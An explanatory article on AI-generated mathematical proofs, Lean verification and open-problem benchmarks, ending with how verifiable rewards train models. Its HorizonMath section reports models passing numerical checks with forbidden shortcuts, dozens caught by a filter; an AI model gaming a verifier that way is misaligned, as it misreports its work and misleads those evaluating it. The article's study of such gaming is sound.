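In words, beyond every number *N* there are two different primes whose difference, squared, is at most 4. With ordinary subtraction, this is the twin prime conjecture. But Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, so subtraction stops at zero and 11 − 101 is 0. The squared difference is therefore 0 for any two primes beyond *N* if the smaller one comes first, and the formal statement follows from the theorem that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would correctly accept that proof, and Comparator would too, because the trusted copy contains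 the mistake.

There are few measurements of how often a formal statement differs from the intended theorem. The best figure for recent AI mathematics comes from the 722 papers that OpenAI published in October 2026. According to Xena, 290 of the results came with Lean code, and for about 38 of these, or 13%, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main results, so these are omissions rather than mistranslations. The 13% doesn't include subtler mistakes like the one with twin primes, which nobody had systematically looked for when the post appeared. Papers without Lean code have other risks, and three of them have been retracted because of a sign error.

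Problems that models solve are especially likely to have flawed or weakened statements. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 formalized open problems contain a mistake that makes them easy. If a model solves 90% of these and 2% of the other 980, it will solve 18 misstated problems and about 20 correctly stated ones. Only 2% of the collection is misstated, but nearly half of the announced solutions would fail to solve the intended problem.

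Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI system on 353 formal statements from an earlier collection of Erdős problems. It resolved nine, which belonged to seven problems, but Adamczewski and Bloom count only four of the seven as unambiguously resolved. Of the other three, one has an answer that depends on what "density" means, and the system settled only some of the parts or a variant of the other two. The formal statements weren't necessarily wrong, since the collection deliberately included parts and variants, but it would be wrong to report that the system solved seven problems. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose the statement that best represented each problem and reviewed the statements that a program had translated.

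Such a review can take minutes or months. Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis takes one line. Xena reports that a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture needed more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The same post discusses the company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what that theorem means, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully.

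He considers the proof's existence the strongest evidence that the statement is right. The proof does rule out some mistakes. If Axiom's system had defined one of the exceptional groups wrongly, the real group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and no valid proof could exist. But if a mistake had added extra groups to the list, the theorem would still be true and easier to prove.

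### Navier–Stokes: the code and the paper differ

On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the problem is whether a smooth flow can break down, with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. Hales describes OpenAI's result as such a "blowup", for a fluid on which an outside force acts. OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof.

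Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, told the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante that the proof has hundreds of thousands of lines and that members of the Lean community had run it through their own checkers, which accepted it. The magazine's *Um brasileiro nos bastidores de uma revolução na matemática* adds that mathematicians are debating whether the result answers the original question. No checker can settle this, because the debate is about which statement the Clay Institute's problem calls for.

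On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge published a different objection. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, the team showed that the Lean proof does not match the paper. Hansen thinks that the Lean code does solve the Navier–Stokes problem and that the mismatch is unlikely to be fatal. OpenAI replied that its models may have produced two different proofs.

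If OpenAI is right, the Lean check covers only one of the two proofs. The theorem is as trustworthy as its formal statement, but the paper's proof still needs refereeing as much as it would without the Lean code. The code may not fill a gap in the paper's proof, though even a fatal error in that proof would not refute the theorem.

Differences of this kind may become more common as researchers publish the code first. *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity from the day after the announcement, describes how mathematicians can now use Lean as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before they have explained it properly. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related problems, held back one result because its Lean check had not finished.

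### The Riemann hypothesis

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published the largest of these proofs on 20 November 2026. It is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude, and it contains about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take almost 600 days.

Bernhard Riemann's hypothesis of 1859 concerns the zeta function, ζ, which mathematicians use to study how the prime numbers are distributed. Mathlib's version of the hypothesis is about every complex number *s* that meets three conditions:

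- ζ(*s*) = 0
- *s* is not −2(*n* + 1) for any natural number *n*
- *s* ≠ 1

For every such *s*, the real part must be 1/2. The second condition excludes the "trivial" zeros −2, −4, −6 and so on, and uses *n* + 1 because Lean's natural numbers start at 0. The third excludes *s* = 1, where ζ has no value, because a function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Without this condition, the hypothesis might depend on the value Mathlib assigns to ζ at 1.

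This statement is unusually trustworthy. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) described it more than a year before Alpöge's proof, so neither he nor Claude could have adapted it to what they could prove. Loeffler and Stoll's project also included a proof of Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, and a faulty definition of the functions involved would probably have caused problems in that proof.

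Andrew Sutherland of MIT kept a public record of the checks. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives these results as of the evening of 20 November:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compiling all 175,187 files | no errors |
| Axioms behind the five main theorems | only the three standard ones |
| Lean's kernel, file by file | accepted all files |
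| nanoda, an independent checker written in Rust | accepted the full proof in 28 minutes |
| con-leche | accepted the full proof in about 3 minutes |
| con-leche, comparing statements | all five theorems match the trusted copies |
| lean4lean, another checker, file by file | accepted all files, five of them only with a higher step limit |
| Comparator | statements and axioms match, replay still running |
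| Lean's kernel on the full exported proof | still running |

Older versions of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, had declined the proof because they did not support one kind of definition in it. Sutherland notes that this was not a rejection.

A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof. By then dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file, and Comparator had confirmed that the theorem exactly matches Mathlib's statement. The communities also list Lean's official kernel, con-leche and con-ron among the programs that had accepted the export. However, ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that Sutherland's page still showed two runs of the official kernel in progress on 22 November. The communities may have relied on a faster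 run elsewhere. In any case, the same kernel had already accepted every file separately.

The exported file contains only the finished proof, with no code that could run on the checker's computer and interfere with the result. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a programming tool from the company whose model wrote the proof, which would be a serious weakness if no one else could repeat them. Anyone with a computer with about 50 GB of memory can download the file and run con-leche in minutes, and Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no error, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*.

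The file also contains a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions closely related to ζ. The proof doesn't cover similar conjectures about many other functions.

The theorem could be false only if several programs by different authors shared a bug that this proof happens to trigger, or if Mathlib's short statement contained a mistake that number theorists have overlooked. Sutherland, quoted in Xataka, put the chance that something is wrong at "approximately zero". This certainty, reached in two days, is greater than referees can give for most published theorems.

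### Certainty without understanding

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the proof of the Riemann hypothesis extremely likely to be correct but added that no human understands it yet, according to ENTER.CO. Levent Alpöge, who published the proof, admits that he did so before mastering much of the surrounding mathematics. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also reports that his work with AI had produced over 250,000 pages.

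Mathematicians use proofs for more than finding out whether a theorem is true. A proof that someone understands may contain a method that works on other problems, or may show which assumptions are unnecessary. The kernel only checks that the proof is valid. If a proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed this check without anyone understanding it, mathematicians could treat existing results that assume the hypothesis as proven, but they couldn't apply the proof's ideas elsewhere until someone had extracted them.

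The length of the code is a poor measure of how hard that will be. The Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has 13 million lines, while the published human proof is 129 pages long, according to Mereja. Those pages rely on a large body of earlier work, and Claude had to formalize the parts that Mathlib lacked. AI-generated code also tends to be longer than necessary. Hales reports that in March 2026 the company Math Inc. produced about 500,000 lines for a theorem on packing spheres in 24 dimensions, which were later pruned to about 200,000. The main ideas behind the Riemann proof may therefore fit into a paper that specialists can read. Rubinstein has already published a draft that explains the methods, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

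The Clay Institute still listed the hypothesis as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require a solution to appear in a suitable publication and win general acceptance among mathematicians, and at least two years must pass after publication before the institute considers a prize. A Lean certificate does not replace that acceptance.

### VP ≠ VNP

Three days after Alpöge's release, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of Valiant's 1979 conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, which concerns how many additions and multiplications are needed to compute certain polynomials. A well-known example compares the determinant of a table of numbers with its permanent. For a table with the rows *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. The two differ only in their signs, but there are fast methods for computing the determinant of a large table, and nobody has found one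 for the permanent. If the conjecture holds, no efficient method using additions and multiplications exists for the permanent.

Both companies published Lean proofs with their papers. According to the Czech technology site Root.cz, three independently written checkers have accepted Anthropic's proof, but there is no public record of a full review by human experts. Root.cz mentions no such outside check of OpenAI's proof. Anthropic's result has therefore passed the same kind of test as the Riemann proof, though with fewer documented checks.

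A reviewer should start with the definitions. The formal statement has to define what counts as an efficient computation, and a small slip could make the theorem trivial. For example, if the definition allowed at most *n* operations for a table with *n* rows and *n* columns, the permanent would be "inefficient" whenever *n* > 1, because it depends on all *n*² entries and combining them takes at least *n*² − 1 operations. That would have nothing to do with the conjecture. There is no sign that either company made such a mistake. If they wrote their definitions separately, a Lean proof that the two versions are equivalent would make a slip in either one much less likely.

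### Yang–Mills: a proof that outsiders cannot check

OpenAI handled another Millennium Prize problem differently. Yang–Mills theory is part of the standard description of elementary particles, and physicists have used it successfully for decades. The prize problem is to prove that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a positive mass. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved the theory's existence. According to Hindustan Times, the proof is 1,147 pages long, and OpenAI has withheld it while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

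Outsiders can't check the Yang–Mills proof as they can the Riemann proof, by running a checker, comparing statements or looking for a gap in the argument. They don't know exactly which theorem OpenAI's model proved. This matters more than usual for Yang–Mills, because a precise statement has to define what it means for a quantum field theory to exist. With only a Lean proof, they could check the logic within days, but they would still have to examine that definition by hand.

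On the same day, OpenAI announced a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, a problem about turning an infinitely thin needle in as little space as possible, and a disproof of a well-known hypothesis about the speed of algorithms. It released the model's output for both, so experts could start examining it. The committee said it would like to be convinced that the Yang–Mills proof is correct before releasing it, which suggests that even the people in charge of the proof had not yet confirmed it.

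## What do AI solutions to open problems show?

A model that solves a problem listed as open can't have copied the whole answer from a published solution, as long as the list is right. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an executive at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. According to *AI and Math State of the Art*, GPT-5 had found ten existing papers and no new proofs. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation". Finding overlooked papers helps mathematicians, but it is evidence of skill at searching rather than at proving theorems.

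Real solutions followed within months. The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem* describes a proof from 4 January 2026 that the model found more or less on its own, after some initial feedback. A second AI tool, Aristotle, translated the proof into Lean and fixed its minor errors. Tao warned against reading too much into such results, because Erdős problems differ in difficulty by several orders of magnitude and nobody has seriously worked on many of the easier ones. A problem that was open for 50 years may therefore have received little or no effort.

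Even if no paper contains the solution, a model may find it by making only a small change to a known method. It may also write an efficient search program that a company then runs on a supercomputer for a month, or a mathematician may guide it towards the right idea. Besiroglu and colleagues wrote down these possibilities before they had any AI solutions to judge, so that nobody could later accuse them of changing their standards.

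### What announcements leave out

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao said that most of the evidence about AI and research mathematics did not come from controlled experiments. Adamczewski and Bloom list the four shortcomings he identified and add a fifth:

1. Reporting bias: people announce successes but not failures, so nobody can calculate a success rate.
2. Cost: they often don't disclose how many attempts they made or how much computing power they used.
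3. Human guidance: the users are probably good mathematicians, and without their prompts outsiders can't tell how much they helped.
4. Contamination: it is often unclear how much of the solution was already in the literature.
5. Comparison across models: different models don't get the same problems under the same conditions.

Reporting bias can be very large. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* mentions a database in which Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven recorded AI attempts at Erdős problems. In January 2026 it showed a success rate of 1–2%, with most successes on easier problems. At that rate, ten announced solutions would come from 500 to 1,000 attempts.

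Contamination is a matter of degree when the problem is open. At one extreme, the model reproduces a solution that everybody else has overlooked. At the other, it combines known techniques in a new way, as mathematicians routinely do. Bloom had criticised the use of his website as a benchmark partly because many of the problems that AI solved were obscure and the solutions were straightforward modifications of well-known techniques.

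### The unit distance conjecture

One solution from 2026 was clearly not of this kind. The unit distance problem asks how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly 1 apart. Three points can form an equilateral triangle, which gives three pairs. Two of these triangles sharing a side give five pairs among four points. Erdős conjectured that for large *n* this maximum grows only slightly faster than *n*. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture.

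Mathematicians had written many papers on the problem, and Bloom counts its solution among three that together mark a "watershed moment". There is little doubt that the disproof is correct. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that the original proof was 18 pages long and that a later Lean version has 1.2 million lines of code. Most of that code proves a deep theorem that the paper could cite but that Lean's library lacked.

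Much less is known about how the model found the disproof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* says that the disproof came up while the company was evaluating an unreleased model. Epoch AI notes that AI companies have revealed little about the experiments behind their most impressive results. The disproof shows that the model could solve a famous problem, but not how many comparable problems it failed to solve or how much the attempts cost.

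The model applied existing results from class field theory, a branch of number theory, to a question about points in the plane. In the editorial comments in Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, Bloom says that this added deep results to the tools available to people who work on such questions. A solution can therefore rely on existing ideas and still teach specialists something.

To compare this model with others, someone would have to give the same problem to models without web access whose training ended before May 2026, and publish the failures as well as the successes. If one of them solved it, that would show the ability was not unique to the unreleased model.

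### 722 manuscripts from one model

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by another unreleased model, and this time it disclosed more. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant enough. The manuscripts form 372 families, each of which can contain a main result and its consequences or alternative proofs. Dividing 722 by 4,000 would therefore count some achievements several times.

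Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but this is only a rough guide to the success rate. OpenAI may have left out correct but minor solutions, some of the published proofs may be wrong, and one family may answer several of the original questions. The rate also depends on how hard the 4,000 problems were. In *AI #189*, thezvi credits the release with solutions to 90 of the top 500 open problems. That would be far more impressive than solving 90 obscure ones, but the figure depends on who ranked the problems.

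According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, most results came from one fixed procedure and took, on average, about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If all 4,000 attempts, including the failed ones, used that much and each of the 372 families counts as one result, the average would be about 32 hours per result (4,000 × 3/372). That is still little computing power for a research result, but it is over ten times the reported average.

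A fixed procedure leaves less room for human guidance than a long conversation with a mathematician. OpenAI made exceptions to the procedure for some results, including one about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, where people edited the write-up for readability. It published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten families but not the prompts, so outsiders can't repeat the experiment or check the prompts for hints. They also can't compare the model with others, because OpenAI has not released or named it.

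The independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI on the release said it included solutions to hundreds of open questions, but they did not endorse the results. Most of the manuscripts came without Lean code. The release still answers Tao's first two objections better than the May announcement did, because readers know roughly how many problems the model tried and how much computing power a typical result took.

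### Open problems that a program can check

Benchmark makers can avoid most of these difficulties by choosing the problems in advance and running the models themselves. They then have to check solutions nobody has seen before. One way to do this is to use problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, a property called a generator–verifier gap.

Hadamard matrices are a good example. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of their positions. The rows (+1, +1) and (+1, −1) form one of size 2. For many years mathematicians had looked for one of size 668 without finding it. A program can check a proposed table by comparing 222,778 pairs of rows, but there are 2<sup>446,224</sup> possible tables, far too many to try.

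This problem is from FrontierMath: Open Problems, a benchmark that Epoch AI started in early 2026 with 14 problems and expanded to 50 in July. Working mathematicians propose the problems, and an editorial board reviews them. A problem at the lowest of the four levels of importance must be at least ten years old, and at least two independent teams must have worked on it. A solution to a problem at the highest level would be among the best mathematical results of the year.

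Each problem has its own verifier. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that some verifiers give only strong numerical evidence. For instance, if a problem asks for a construction that works for every whole number, the model submits an algorithm, and the verifier runs it on several large numbers for which nobody knows a construction. The algorithm could still fail for some other number. highlearningrate's newsletter *FrontierMath Gets a Full Proof, AMD Opens the Training Pipeline* (2026) reports that Epoch AI counted a problem about a Galois group as solved only after two mathematicians had turned the models' output into a full proof.

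Verifiers can also miss correct solutions. On 31 July 2026 Epoch AI removed two problems because it judged that their verifiers would not recognise correct solutions reliably enough. One was to find a surface with many singular points, such as sharp tips. The other was to find an algorithm that decides whether a knot can be undone by passing its string through itself just once. Epoch AI had given the knot problem its highest importance rating.

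Some of the other problems may be impossible. A program can confirm that a table is a Hadamard matrix, but a failed search doesn't prove that none exists. Epoch AI estimates that 10–40% of the problems have no solution of the required form, so even a perfect system might solve only 30 of the 50. In September Epoch AI removed a problem that asked for a counterexample, because it no longer expected to find one small enough for the verifier to check.

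Mathematicians and AI systems have solved several of the problems, but it is hard to classify the solutions as human or AI. In August a team solved a problem about M<sub>23</sub>, a group of symmetries for which mathematicians had long sought a matching polynomial. One member of the team said that separating the human reasoning from the AI's would be practically impossible, and Epoch AI first classified the result as human. It provisionally classified the Hadamard matrix, found by three people and Claude, as an AI solution. In September it introduced the label "human + AI" for problems in which AI was instrumental but not autonomous. Epoch AI relies heavily on the solvers' own accounts of their work to make these decisions.

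Epoch AI has also changed its mind about which solutions matter. The first problem that AI solved was about hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points). It came from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times to solve it, according to an Epoch AI announcement quoted by Human Progress. In July Epoch AI removed the problem because it decided in hindsight that the problem was not notable enough. The removal may well be right, but it lowers AI's count. People often learn how easy a problem was only after it is solved, and an equally minor problem can stay on the list while it remains unsolved.

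Because Epoch AI retires solved problems, it does not give the models percentage scores, and since June it has not displayed failed attempts. It sells access to the verifiers, so far only to OpenAI. Buyers must report their successes to Epoch AI, so outsiders will hear about OpenAI's solutions but may not learn how many attempts they took.

### HorizonMath

*Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (Wang, Motwani and colleagues, 2026) presents HorizonMath, a benchmark with public verifiers. It has 113 problems, 103 unsolved and ten with known solutions for comparison. Most require an exact formula for a number known only as a decimal. Others involve finding a better construction than the best published one, or an object that may not exist.

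One of these numbers comes from an integral in a 2024 paper on mathematical physics. Models see only its first few digits, 1.77425. GPT-5.4 Pro proposed the formula

Γ(1/4)²/(8√π) + Γ(3/4)²/√π,

where Γ is a standard function that extends factorials to fractions. The formula agrees with the integral to 140 digits, so a coincidence is practically impossible. Agreement still isn't a proof, and the benchmark would accept the formula after just 20 digits. In this case Wang and colleagues also give a derivation.

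A model could pass such a numerical check by computing the integral step by step and returning the result as its "formula". A language model therefore inspects the submitted code for forbidden shortcuts. It rejected 50 numerically correct answers from GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's coding tool Codex and 43 from GPT-5.4 Pro. Both models solved far fewer problems legitimately, so without this filter, shortcuts would account for most of their scores. Experts also checked the new results because the filter may make mistakes.

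The best system, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, solved 13 of the 113 problems, or 11.5%. It solved seven of the ten with known solutions and six of the 103 open problems, or about 6%. Because it missed three problems with known solutions, its low score isn't due only to impossible tasks. The six solutions to open problems are new results, but some of those problems may have been open mainly because few people had tried them. The integral, for example, had been in print for only two years.

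### FrontierMath Erdős

A benchmark that requires a machine-checked proof can include many more kinds of problems, because the answer no longer has to be an object that a program can test. It can also include false conjectures if the model is allowed to prove their negations. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom went through the 652 open problems on his website and picked those he considered most interesting and difficult. A solution to each had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a human found it. He estimates that AI had previously solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre.

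The 68 conjectures come from 65 numbered problems. One is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a colour. Mathematicians know that the answer is 5, 6 or 7, so the benchmark has a separate conjecture for each number. A proof that the answer is 5 would also disprove the other two conjectures and could raise a model's score by more than four points. Seven other problems concern Sidon sets, in which no two pairs of numbers have the same sum, and one new idea might solve several of them.

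Fifty of the formal statements come from Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's open-source library of open problems in Lean. Each model has one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It works without human help or internet access, but it can use algebra software and search 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. It disproved problem 74 in 15 hours for $218 and proved problem 126 in 16 hours for $247. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

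#### What two out of 68 means

Sixty-eight attempts at $300 each cost $20,400, or about $10,000 for each of the two solutions. Adamczewski and Bloom consider this a modest price for solving an important open problem, and few mathematicians could work on one for long on that budget. But this is an average over problems of very different difficulty, so another $10,000 spent on the remaining ones would probably buy much less than one solution.

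The actual cost was higher. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch AI's software calculated costs at the rates for GPT-5.6 Sol, which were about half the real ones. Attempts that seemed to reach the $300 limit had cost $545–572. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore counted only solutions that cost at most $300 at the real prices, which excluded a $405 disproof of problem 1. The 65 attempts that reached the limit must have cost about $36,000, or about $12,000 per solution if the disproof is included.

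The correction can't have credited Astra with an over-budget solution, but it may have excluded one that Astra could have finished within budget. The budget display showed only about $160 of spending when the model had used $300. If the display had shown that the money was about to run out, the model might have finished sooner.

Solving two problems when a rival solved none does not show that Astra is better than any particular rival. Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, differed on only two problems, both of which Astra solved. If the models were equally good, there would be a 50% chance of the same model solving both. Astra would have needed six wins and no losses for the difference to be statistically significant. A score of zero out of 68 is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 5%, and Astra's score of two out of 68 is compatible with a rate between 0.4% and 10%.

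Further attempts give better evidence that Astra's success was not luck. Epoch AI reran the same model on most of the problems, with larger budgets and some changes to the harness. The table includes the original run.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
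| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra made eight attempts at problems 74 and 126 outside the benchmark run, and every one succeeded for less than $300. A model with an even chance on each attempt would succeed all eight times in 1 of 256 cases. The other four models each tried each problem once and failed both times, which a model with an even chance would do a quarter of the time. Their eight failures together make it unlikely that all four are as good as Astra on these problems. Running each of them six times on problem 74 would be a cheap way to assess them individually.

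In the wider attempts, the cheapest solutions of the five solved problems cost $1,586 in total, but all the attempts together cost over $220,000, or $44,000 per solved problem. An announcement that gave only the first figure would be accurate but would leave out most of the spending. Astra tried 56 of the 63 other conjectures two to five times each without solving any. The first run had already produced the disproof of problem 1, so the extra spending added only the solutions to problems 548 and 571.

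#### Earlier and later results

Astra's 2.9% doesn't imply that it is about as capable as Tsoukalas and colleagues' system, which resolved nine of 353 statements, or 2.5%. Bloom chose his 68 problems because they seemed hard, while the 353 were all the Erdős statements in Formal Conjectures at the time, including easier variants. A system could solve nine of the easier variants without solving any of Bloom's problems.

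By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to the results page for Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark. Many of the solutions were in OpenAI's October release. This 25% combines the work of everyone who tried, with any budget, so it is not a score for any model. It still provides a check on the release, one that OpenAI could not influence by choosing which results to publish. Bloom had selected the problems in August, and within about two months people and AI systems had solved 12 that Astra had not solved in any of Epoch AI's attempts.

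The benchmark may also miss real solutions, because a model has to write its proof in Lean within the budget. A model gets no credit for showing that a conjecture would settle a famous open problem such as the Collatz conjecture, although mathematicians would often regard that result as conclusive. The problems come from Erdős and Bloom's favorite fields. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes answers to Erdős's problems as AI's greatest mathematical successes, so results from this collection may overstate AI's ability in the rest of mathematics.

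### What is in the solutions?

Problem 1 is probably the oldest of Erdős's open problems, which he dated to 1931, when he was 18. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. In a set of *n* numbers built by doubling, the largest number is half of 2<sup>*n*</sup>, as 8 is half of 16. The set 3, 5, 6 and 7 has a smaller largest number, about 44% of 16. Erdős asked whether the largest number must always be at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>*n*</sup>. Mathematicians had found sets where the fraction was 22%. Astra proved that the fraction can be as small as you like, so the answer is no.

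Problem 548, the Erdős–Sós conjecture from 1962, has an unexpectedly short proof. The conjecture is that any network of *n* points with more than (*k* − 2)*n*/2 links contains every tree with *k* points, where a tree is a connected network without loops. For *k* = 3, this means that if there are more than *n*/2 links, two of them must meet at a point, which is easy to see. Mathematicians had proved many special cases, but the general case had remained open for over 60 years.

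Astra's proof uses every possible ordering of the *n* points. For each ordering, it counts the points linked to the first point. If the network has *m* links, these counts add up to 2*m*(*n* − 1)!, because either end of each link can come first and the other *n* − 1 points can follow in any order. The key lemma is that this total is at most (*k* − 2)*n*! if the network does not contain some tree with *k* points. Dividing both expressions by 2(*n* − 1)! shows that *m* is at most (*k* − 2)*n*/2, as the conjecture requires.

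The proof counts the same thing in two ways, which is a standard technique, and proves the lemma by induction. The hard part was finding this particular count and the right bound for it. Specialists had missed this short argument for decades, so a problem's age and the number of papers about it don't reliably indicate how complicated its solution must be.

Repeated solutions also give some evidence of where the ideas came from. Bloom's first impression is that Astra's six disproofs of problem 74 contain three different arguments, and its four proofs of problem 126 also contain three. A model that had memorised a forgotten paper would more likely have given the same argument each time. The disproofs of problem 1, though, seem to be essentially the same. Bloom considers problem 571 the hardest of the five and expects experts to need some time to understand how its proof relates to earlier work.

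### Solving problems and finding them

Adamczewski and Bloom argue that success on open problems directly measures whether AI can advance the frontier of a research field. They quote Daniel Litt's view that "discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much more difficult than proving them". FrontierMath Erdős, FrontierMath: Open Problems and HorizonMath all give the AI a question that someone else has already found, made precise and judged worth answering.

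Litt's point is a weaker objection to open problems than it may seem. Astra had to find the key lemma for the Erdős–Sós conjecture as well as prove it, and finding it was probably harder. Besiroglu and colleagues similarly expect open problems to give some evidence of "research taste", including the ability to choose a promising direction. But they add that mathematics, like chess, may turn out to be unusually easy for AI because it is so formal.

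Mathematicians can judge a lemma by whether it helps to prove the theorem, but they have no such target when they are looking for a new question. Litt says that in his own research he mainly tries to find the most basic situation that mathematicians don't understand, and that solving problems comes second. A system could solve all 68 of Bloom's problems without being able to find questions like these, since Erdős had already found them.

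In mid-2026 Bloom wrote that AI had so far used existing ideas, often creatively, to fill gaps between things mathematicians already knew. He wanted to see whether it could invent techniques that extend that knowledge. Experts can look for signs of this, such as a method that works on other problems or changes how they understand a field. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem* reports one promising case. Tao thought the model's work on problem 1196 revealed a new connection between the structure of whole numbers and the theory of random processes, which would matter well beyond that problem.

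Predictions about the limits of AI solutions have not held up well. Dan Romik, another member of Epoch AI's editorial board, expected that for at least a year any AI breakthroughs would have fairly short proofs and would mostly be counterexamples or rare objects. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared a few months later and is neither short nor a counterexample. Its Lean code is still 76,000 lines long after Anthropic cut it from 17.4 million, according to thezvi's *AI #196*. Romik had used the Riemann hypothesis to explain the limits of FrontierMath: Open Problems, whose verifiers could have recognised a disproof but not a proof.

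But a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would still be answering someone else's question, so the proof wouldn't show whether the model can find good questions itself. To test that, researchers could mix questions written by models with questions written by mathematicians, hide their origin, and ask specialists which ones they would work on for a month. This would measure only first impressions, because a question's value depends on the mathematics it leads to, which took decades to develop for some of Erdős's questions.

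## How do verified answers train a model?

A program that checks answers on a benchmark can also check a model's answers during training. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts a problem several times, a verifier checks each attempt, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters so that successful attempts become more likely. Mint attributes part of AI's rapid progress in mathematics to this kind of training, since answers are right or wrong and models can learn from their mistakes.

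People could not check all the attempts a model makes in training. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a training run by the Chinese company DeepSeek that had 10,400 steps with 512 attempts each, or more than five million attempts. By comparison, First Proof needed thirty referees to check 39 attempts.

### One step of training

Suppose the problem is again to count the regions of a circle with 1,000 points on its edge, and two of a model's eight attempts end with the right number. The verifier gives those two a reward of 1 and the others 0. The software then works out how each reward *r*<sub>i</sub> compares with the rest of the group:

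advantage of attempt *i* = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − mean) / standard deviation

The mean is 2/8, or 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. A correct attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73, and a wrong one has −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58. The eight advantages add up to zero.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. The software raises the probability of each token in an attempt with a positive advantage and lowers it in an attempt with a negative advantage. The change is bigger when the advantage is further from zero.

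*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced this method as Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). An older method trains a second network to predict how well the model will do. GRPO uses the group's average score instead, which saves a lot of computing power. To keep changes to the model small, clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set ratio in one update, and a penalty discourages the model from moving too far from an earlier version of itself.

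All tokens in an attempt share the same advantage, so if a solution contains a false step but still ends with the right number, training makes the false step more likely too. Over many attempts, failed ones that contain the same step offset this increase.

### The supply of hard problems

A correct attempt counts for more when fewer of the other attempts succeed. If only one of eight attempts is correct, its advantage is +2.65, whereas if seven are correct, each of them gets +0.38. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the problem adds nothing to training. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore uses a variant called DAPO, which keeps only groups with at least one correct and one incorrect attempt.

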